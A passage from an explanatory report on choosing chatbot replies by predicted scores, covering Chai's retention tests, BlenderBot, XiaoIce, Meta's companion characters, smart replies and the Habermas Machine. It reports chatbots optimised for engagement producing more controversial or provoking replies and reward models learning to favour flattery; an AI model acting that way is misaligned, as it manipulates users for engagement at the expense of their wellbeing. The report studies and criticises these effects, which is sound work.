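The study's abstract also blurs the difference between chat length and retention. It says selection lengthened chats by up to 70%, "which translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%. But the version with that retention gain lengthened chats by only 16.8%, and the 70% appears to come from a separate test with more candidates.

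It isn't clear why the no-retry score worked so well. All three scores changed the retry rate by about the same amount, so the number of retries can't explain the difference in retention. Perhaps the no-retry score was better at avoiding the worst replies, which make people give up on an app. A test with star ratings gives some indirect support. Reward models that predicted at least two or at least three stars out of four lengthened chats by 8.7% and 9.8%, while one that predicted four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which could be chance. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding excellent ones, though this test measured only chat length.

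Selection increased both chat length and retention, but the gain in one was a poor predictor of the gain in the other. This result isn't over-optimisation, because even selecting by the continuation score raised retention.

The retention gains also grew over the month, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. Irvine and colleagues take this to mean that the share of remaining users declines exponentially, but a power law fits better. If the share after t days is proportional to t^(−a) without selection and t^(−b) with it, the ratio of the two is

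t^(a−b) ≈ 1 + (a − b)·log t

when a and b are close. Under exponential decline, the gain would grow at least in proportion to the number of days itself. In either case, a test that lasts only a day or two would miss much of the effect.

### More candidates, more data and more delay

Separate tests measured how other choices affected chat length.

| Change | Effect on average chat length |
|---|---|
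| 8 candidates instead of 4 | +6.90% |
| 16 candidates instead of 4 | +13.62% |
| One second of extra delay | −3.01% |
| Two seconds of extra delay | −6.10% |
| Ten times as much training data for the reward model | +11.4 points |
| Ten times as many parameters in the reward model | +5.0 points |

The last two rows show how much each change added to the reward model's percentage gain over not selecting among replies, estimated from trends across several sizes. More behavioural data helped about twice as much as a larger reward model.

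Chat length rose by nearly 7% from 4 candidates to 8 and again from 8 to 16, with no sign of a peak. The expected maximum of independent normal draws follows a similar pattern, rising by 0.39 standard deviations in the first step and 0.34 in the second. But Irvine and colleagues report no retention figures for 8 or 16 candidates, so the extra candidates may have increased return visits less, or not at all.

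If each second of delay causes a loss of about 3%, a delay of four and a half seconds would cancel the gain from increasing to 16 candidates. The researchers kept four candidates as a compromise between quality, cost and delay. Chai Research says that 32 or more made the app too slow to test.

The reward model also worked with a generator it wasn't designed for. Without selection, Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J, produced chats 16.4% longer than the original chatbot's. Choosing among four drafts had a larger effect, lengthening the original chatbot's chats by 36.9%. Pygmalion with selection produced chats 54.3% longer than those of the original without it, close to the sum of the two effects.

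### Gaps in the Chai study

Chai Research ran the study on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It released the anonymised conversations and labels, so other researchers could check the reward models, but they can't repeat the live tests without access to the users. The paper reports only relative changes in retention and doesn't give the starting figure. If 10 out of 100 new users would normally have been active on day 30, a gain of 30% would mean 13 were.

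The text is also unfinished. It has the placeholder "X%" where the margin of error for 16 candidates and the gain from setting K to 2 should be, and a sentence about the results for retry labels breaks off. The 13.62% figure is therefore less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

Newer generators may benefit less from the same method, just as the commercial models benefited less in the persuasion trials. GPT-J is smaller and much older than those models, so it probably produced more bad drafts for the reward model to filter out.

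The average chat length leaves out the heaviest users because it includes only conversations of up to 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% more than 5,000. The researchers set the limit because the tail was so long that the average would never stabilize. A power law with the slope they drew through the tail, −1.8, has an infinite theoretical average. The limit makes the figures more stable, but a change that lengthened 90-message chats to 600 messages would remove those chats from the average and lower it.

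### Side effects of engagement signals

The Chai study didn't report what the selected replies were like. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using a different chatbot, Meta's BlenderBot. They had 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot to the public and as many from users. They trained classifiers to predict six signals about the user's next message, such as whether the user would respond, how long the response would be and how positive it would sound. For each test conversation, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidates, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted signal.

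Five crowdworkers compared each selected reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one and picked the better of the two, or called a tie, based on how sensible, engaging and friendly the replies were. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies' other properties, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

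| What the score predicts | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Next message has 20 or more words | +12.0* | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Next message has 5 or more words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| 5 or more words, positive or neutral | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
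| 5 or more words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| 5 or more words, joyful | +9.5* | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting messages for their likelihood of getting any reply from the user, the criterion closest to Chai's continuation label, made BlenderBot more controversial and no more popular with the crowdworkers. Pang and colleagues suggest that some of the selected messages may provoke users into answering once more. Selecting by the joy score halved the share of controversial messages and produced messages that people preferred.

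With about 200 replies per version, the difference between 9% and 12.5% unfriendly replies is only seven replies and could be chance. The rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% is also borderline, but the fall to 8.5% is less likely to be chance. The preference results are a little less reliable than the asterisks suggest, because the researchers collected a second batch of 100 judgements only for versions that did well enough in the first.

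The score predicting whether the user would reply at all barely separated good candidates from bad. The classifier gave BlenderBot's ordinary replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1, and the selected ones 0.999. It was right only 68% of the time on a balanced test set, so differences between scores this high may have been mostly error. Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how long the rest of the conversation would be, which is closer to what a company wants to know, but they couldn't train an effective classifier.

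Almost every score increased the share of replies that sought information, in some cases to nearly twice the ordinary rate. A question, like the one to Ravi in Dana's batch, is an easy way to get an answer. Selecting for messages of at least five words also produced more off-topic questions.

A filter for unwanted replies might keep the benefits of these signals. When Pang and colleagues removed selected replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the joy score's lead over the ordinary chatbot rose from 9.5 points to 16.8. This overstates the benefit, because they left the ordinary chatbot's bad replies in the comparison. A real filter would also need an acceptable replacement for each reply it removed. Scoring for joy could have another drawback, since Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy could keep users from discussing injustice or misfortune. For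 instance, a user whose mother is ill may not want the reply most likely to get a cheerful answer.

### Turns per session in XiaoIce

Companies were ranking replies for engagement before Chai. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a Microsoft companion that launched in China in 2014. XiaoIce collected candidate replies from a database of past conversations, a neural generator, and a store of sentences from lectures and news. A ranker scored the candidates, and the system sent a random one from those that scored above a threshold.

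People labelled the ranker's training examples from 0 to 2, where 0 meant the reply would probably end the conversation and 2 meant it was empathetic, fitted the character and would probably move the conversation forward. For a user with a stomach ache, "Have you been drinking hot water?" scored 1, while an invitation to come and talk as a distraction scored 2. Because a single score covered both empathy and keeping the user talking, a reply advising the user to see a doctor might have scored badly.

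Zhou and colleagues measured success by the average number of conversation turns per session, which rose from 5 in the first version to 23 by 2018. XiaoIce gained voice, images and 230 skills over the same period, so the increase can't all be attributed to the ranker. In a more specific test, adding the neural generator and the store of sentences to the candidate pool raised the average by 0.5 turns in two weeks.

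The developers recognised that longer sessions could be a misleading sign of engagement. A vague reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen the current chat but make the user less likely to return, while a skill that completes a task quickly shortens the chat but can make the companion more useful. They therefore averaged turns per session over one to six months. Even so, a module for recognising users' feelings made no significant difference to this measure, while the number of active users on the social network Weibo grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Without figures for the control group's growth, we can't tell how much of this increase the module caused, but any effect it had would not have been visible in turns per session.

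### Meta's companions in 2026

Companion services disclose little about how they choose replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls the design of two popular services, Character.AI and Replika, "opaque". The paper describes in detail the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which run on a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

Meta's process uses selection mainly to create training data. The next version of the chatbot learns from the highest-scoring replies to real users' messages, if they pass a threshold. The main reward model predicts which reply trained annotators would find more engaging. Two smaller models help rank the candidates by predicting whether the user will continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. The paper describes no ranking of drafts during live chats, apart from safety checks that can reject a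 reply. Chai Research also planned to move from selection to training, so that a single draft would perform as well as the best of several.

Nie and colleagues decided against using the behavioural signals directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could exploit biases in the signals. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-up can learn to favour flattery. Users also tended to react to a final answer but not to earlier clarifying questions, which made the signal favour long answers over useful questions. The proportion of positive reactions differed between types of chat, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A reward model could therefore score the type of chat instead of the reply.

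Annotators' preferences were also an imperfect guide to engagement. For the twelfth version of the chatbot, a reward model scored the new replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic. But in a live test, total engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the average share of periods in which users were active barely changed. The team attributes this to over-optimisation in training and now aims to keep the reward model's figure below 65% for each new version. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved engagement, raising total engagement among active users by up to 19.4% and the average share of active periods by up to 8.8%.

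Those live tests lasted seven days, compared with Chai's thirty. They are also a form of selection, since a company that keeps the versions with higher engagement favours whatever behaviour produced it. This can happen even if no scorer uses an engagement signal.

The content of a user's follow-up message is more informative than the fact that they sent one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a training method that rewrites an unsatisfactory reply based on what the user said next. With this method, a complaint helps correct the reply, whereas a label based only on whether the user continued the conversation would count that reply as a success.

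### What retention leaves unmeasured

A person can return on day 30 because the chats are fun, because they help, or because the person has come to depend on them and sees friends less often. All three count equally toward retention. Chai Research counts someone as retained after a single message that day, so the measure also doesn't distinguish a short hello from six hours of conversation.

The papers on Chai, XiaoIce and Meta's characters do not report whether the chatbots affected users' loneliness or dependence, and their engagement figures cannot show whether users benefited or were harmed. Nie and colleagues cite a 2025 paper titled *AI companions reduce loneliness*, but if a chatbot did so by helping someone make friends and stop using the app, retention would fall. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that flattery could raise retention even while harming users' relationships.

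XiaoIce's developers set one limit on engagement, a 30-minute timeout per session to protect users' health. Their logs included a text conversation that lasted more than 29 hours and 7,151 turns. That conversation would have ranked highest if replies had been scored only by the number of turns.

A company could measure these effects with the random groups it already uses. It would ask users at the start and after a month how lonely they felt, how often they saw other people, and whether they had tried to cut down on their use. It would also have to survey the people who had left. If selection keeps more of the lonely users on the app, the remaining users will be lonelier on average than those in the control group, even if the chatbot hasn't made anyone lonelier.

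## Experiments where people choose, or the score counts everyone

Chai's scorer learned from users' behaviour but still chose every reply for them. Researchers have also tested tools that show a person several suggested messages and let them decide what to send. Another design keeps the automatic scorer but has it combine the predicted views of everyone in a group, so that no single party's goal determines the choice.

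### Smart replies between strangers

Smart replies are short suggestions that appear under an incoming message and that the user can send with a tap. They made up 12% of the messages sent through Gmail in 2017. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested how smart replies affect both people in a chat. In the first experiment, 219 pairs of crowdworkers had to agree on three ways Mechanical Turk could better handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly decided, separately for each person, whether Google's smart replies would appear. No participant knew whether their partner had them.

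On average, 14.3% of messages were smart replies, and people with access to them sent 10.2% more messages per minute. After the chat, participants rated how cooperative and how dominant their partner was, and how close they felt to them. These ratings came from the person who received the messages, whereas in SOTOPIA a model judge rates the relationship.

People who tap suggestions often may differ from people who rarely do, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Hohenstein and colleagues instead used the random assignment. Roughly speaking, they divided the difference in ratings between partners with and without access by the difference in use. By this estimate, people who used more smart replies came across as more cooperative (p = 0.018), and their partners felt closer to them (p = 0.007). The partners also wrote more positive messages. The effect on cooperativeness was modest, about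 2.2 points at the average rate of use, on a scale that appears to run from 7 to 49.

By contrast, the more smart replies people thought their partner had used, the less cooperative and more dominant they rated that partner, regardless of actual use. Their guesses were poor, with a correlation of 0.22 between suspected and actual use, so someone who typed every word could still be rated as less cooperative. But the researchers didn't assign suspicion at random. Participants guessed after the chat, and some may have suspected a partner of using smart replies because they already disliked that partner.

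Other evidence on suspicion is mixed. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the impression that someone has outsourced a personal effort. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports a contrary finding in its title.

In the second experiment, another 291 pairs saw Google's suggestions, only positive ones such as "I like it", only negative ones such as "No you are not", or none. Conversations with negative suggestions had a more negative tone than those with positive ones or with Google's. These differences nearly vanished when the researchers left out the messages people had sent by tapping suggestions. People were free to ignore the negative suggestions, but enough of them used these to change the tone. Letting people choose is therefore only a partial safeguard, because whoever writes the suggestions still influences what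 gets sent.

### Rephrasing an argument about guns

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested suggestions meant to help the listener. In October 2022, 1,574 people in the United States chatted online about gun policy. The researchers paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who didn't, and in some pairs gave one person an assistant based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. The assistant offered three rewordings before that person's first message of more than four words was sent, and again at every other turn after that. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit one, or keep the original.

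All three rewordings were supposed to keep the writer's position unchanged. If Dana typed "Mondays are your job", the assistant might suggest "I understand that night shifts make Mondays hard, but I'd like to keep the rota". Ravi would still get a refusal, but it would show that Dana had read his message.

Writers accepted a rewording about two-thirds of the time. The paper reports 1,798 accepted rewordings, but its later analysis covers "all 899" replaced messages, exactly half as many, so each one may have been counted twice. The accepted versions covered the same topics as the originals but contained more positive emotion, hedging and acknowledgement.

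The partners of assisted writers benefited most. In chats with at least one intervention, they rated conversation quality, which covered feeling heard, understood and respected, about 4 percentage points higher than people in equally long control chats. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a measure of respect for people who disagree with them about guns. In chats with all four planned interventions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The assisted writers did not report better conversations, but their reciprocity rose by nearly as much as their partners'. Opinions on gun policy shifted slightly in all the chats, and the assistant did not increase the shift.

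The 6-point figure comes from only the 44% of participants whose chats ran to full length, and it relies on the assumption that the interventions did not affect who stayed. When Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no sign that the effects had lasted.

The control group had no assistant, so the trial can't separate the effect of the rewordings from the effect of the pause they caused. Someone who has to look at a message again before sending it may soften it without help. The trial also doesn't show how much the writer's choice mattered, since all three options were considerate. To find out, researchers would need a group in which the program sent one of the three at random.

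### How the Habermas Machine chooses a statement

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, writes a statement that a group of people with different opinions might all endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on questions such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

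Each member of a group, usually five people, privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A 70-billion-parameter language model generates 16 candidate statements from all the opinions. A smaller, personalised reward model then predicts from each member's opinion how much that member would agree with each candidate. These predictions rank the candidates for each member, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

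```
group_statement(question, opinions):
    candidates = generator.sample(question, opinions, 16)
    for each member:
        for each candidate:
            score = reward_model(question, member.opinion, candidate)
        member.ranking = candidates ordered by score
    return schulze_winner(all rankings)
```

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the candidates two at a time and counts how many members prefer each. A candidate that beats every other one wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest victory. Near-identical candidates don't split the vote, which matters when a language model writes them all.

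The machine repeats this procedure to produce several statements, which the members then rank. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes four statements per round in the data from one of the experiments. The same voting rule picks the winner, this time using real votes. Each member writes a private critique of the winner, and the machine drafts, scores and selects again with the critiques as extra input. The members rank the revised statements and finally choose between the winners of the two rounds. In this report's terms, the process combines best-of-n with a group score, selection by people, and one round of refinement.

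### Three flatmates and three statements

Suppose Dana and Ravi have a third flatmate, Mei, and all three have written down what they think about the cleaning rota. The numbers below are invented predictions of how much each flatmate would agree, on a scale from 0 to 10, with each of three candidate statements.

| Candidate statement | Dana | Ravi | Mei | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
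| "We should keep the rota as it is." | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4.7 | 2 |
| "We should swap slots when someone's shifts change." | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| "We should share the cost of a cleaner." | 1 | 8 | 7 | 5.3 | 1 |

Dana ranks the rota first and the cleaner last. Ravi and Mei each put the cleaner slightly ahead of both the rota and the swap, so it beats each of them by two votes to one. The Schulze method therefore picks the cleaner. It uses only rankings, which don't show how strongly Dana objects.

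An average of the scores, the equal-weighted score from the discussion of probability theory extended to three people, would pick the swap. So would a rule that looks only at the least satisfied member. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used a family of such rules in the machine's predecessor:

W = [(1/n) · Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

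Here n is the number of members, u_i is member i's predicted agreement, and α sets how strongly the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the rule gives the average score, and as α grows it approaches the lowest score. At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, the rule uses the geometric mean. Bakker and colleagues compared values of α with real groups and found no reliable difference in average or lowest agreement. One possible reason is that the same draft often wins under several values, as the swap does here.

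Using scores requires assuming that Dana's 7 means the same as Ravi's 7, and a member can gain influence by exaggerating their scores. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* (2026), a follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine, lists both as drawbacks of the approach used by the machine's predecessor.

In this example, a small prediction error could change the winner. If Mei would really give the swap 7 and the cleaner 6, the swap would win. People can correct such mistakes in the critique stage. Dana might write that she can't afford a cleaner, and a revised statement could propose one only if all three can pay.

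### Results with real groups

Two comparisons suggest that selection contributed a good deal to people's approval of the statements. Bakker and colleagues found that people preferred statements picked by predicted group approval to statements from the same fine-tuned model without the ranking step. Tessler and colleagues later removed parts of the Habermas Machine one at a time. According to the follow-up essay, the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that groups endorsed.

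To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

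This is a clear but moderate lead over amateurs, and it is little evidence of how the machine compares with professional mediators. The article's summary overstates the results by listing perceived fairness among the machine's advantages. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion, but the detailed results show no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

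In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a later version simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran a further test in which everyone wrote critiques but only some of the new statements used them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, which suggests that the content of the critiques helped.

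The researchers also measured whether group members came to agree more. Their index of agreement is the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a five-person group split four to one scores 60. The index rose by about eight points on average after deliberation. One person changing sides in a group of five typically moves it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one net switch to the majority side in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of groups in full agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

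Agreement stayed the same in 75 groups that read and rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, but those groups also skipped the critiques, so they spent less time thinking about the issue. Opinions converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, which suggests that the mediation process, or a good statement from any source, caused the convergence.

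Tessler and colleagues used numerical representations of the texts to estimate that initial statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching the minority's average share of the group, and that revised statements gave them 0.36. But members' own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. The number of statements on the majority's side did not predict these shifts, so repetition of the majority view probably didn't cause them.

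Most participants came from a crowdsourcing site, but 200 formed a representative sample of the UK population. These 200 discussed nine questions, including Brexit and asylum policy, over three weekly sessions in 2023. Their gains in agreement were similar to those of the other participants. Opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions, but not on Brexit. The sessions had no expert testimony and the machine can't check facts, so a statement can win wide support and still contain an error that participants share.

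### Uniform wording, hidden dissent and predicted votes

Hohenstein and colleagues suggest that if millions of people choose from the same suggestions, their messages may come to sound alike. The assistant in the gun-policy trial did push messages towards the same polite features. Suggestions can also affect what people type themselves, since people whose partners used more smart replies typed more positive messages. But seeing suggestions may not be enough to change how people write. A study summarised in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* found that people who saw smart replies didn't write more positively, even though the replies were more positive than human messages. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) instead tested a program that raised points a group had not yet considered, and found a wider range of arguments even when people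 knew it was an AI. These experiments were all short, so they can't rule out a gradual loss of personal style over years.

A statement that everyone endorses may also hide disagreement. The agreement index treats "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" alike, so it can reach 100 while some members still have serious doubts. In about a third of rounds, participants thought their own original opinion expressed their view better than the final group statement did. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a disagreement openly, and that people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without sharing every view in it. This defence is reasonable if the statement does describe the disagreement. But a scorer trained on predicted approval does not separately reward statements that do so, and the follow-up essay warns that in very large groups the result could be short, bland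 text.

Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so optimising for it may undermine people's freedom to speak for themselves. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, dispute the widespread view that AI holds promise for citizens' assemblies. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, add that assemblies build skills that citizens keep only by practising them. A program that writes the compromise for a group could therefore produce a better text but leave its members with less practice at reaching compromises.

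The Habermas Machine has members rank and criticise real statements, but only after it has eliminated most of the drafts by predicting how members would rank them. This most disadvantages people whose views it predicts badly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that these could include people who write in non-standard English, and suggests showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. Members could also misstate their opinions to influence the result, and the machine's design assumes that they don't.

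Bakker and colleagues secretly left some group members' opinions out of the model's input, and those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. This shows that the statements depend on what people write. It also means that people who write nothing, or who are affected by the decision but aren't in the group, can't count on the score to protect them.

### Later studies and public consultations

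There appears to be no independent replication of the Habermas Machine trials yet. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, from October 2026, reuses data from the representative sample, so it doesn't test the machine on new groups. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The survey didn't show them any AI-written statements, so it measures reluctance to take part, not satisfaction with the result. That reluctance matters because an assembly that sceptics avoid no longer represents the public.

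Governments have used related tools. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use issue. The UK government used similar tools to group the views of over 100,000 respondents before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. These tools organise what people have said rather than choose a statement by predicted votes, so their use is not evidence that the Habermas Machine's method works outside experiments.

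*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because AI mediation still requires participants to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Delegation would save them that effort, but it would also remove some of their chances to notice a wrong prediction.

### From group statements to ordinary dialogue

The smart-reply and gun-policy experiments used ordinary two-person chats, although between strangers who were unlikely to meet again. In the Habermas Machine's trials, the members never spoke to each other. Each wrote privately to a neutral mediator and judged a text addressed to the whole group. Dana's agent, by contrast, speaks for Dana, and Ravi can answer, refuse or hold a grudge. The follow-up essay acknowledges that private mediation offers little chance to build trust or empathy, which may determine whether people later carry out what they agreed.

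The scorer also had unusually good information, because members had written an average of 65 words each on the exact question, whereas Ravi has mentioned only his night shifts and the Monday cleaning. Participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, while endorsing the cleaner would cost Dana money. The bargaining games better show what people accept when they have something to lose.

The voting rule can't settle a disagreement between two people, because whenever Dana and Ravi rank two replies differently, the vote is tied at one each. To count both of them, an agent would have to either compare how strongly each feels, with the risk of exaggeration that comes with scores, or set a minimum that every reply must meet for both. The personalised reward model would still be useful for either method, provided Ravi could tell the agent when its prediction about him was wrong.
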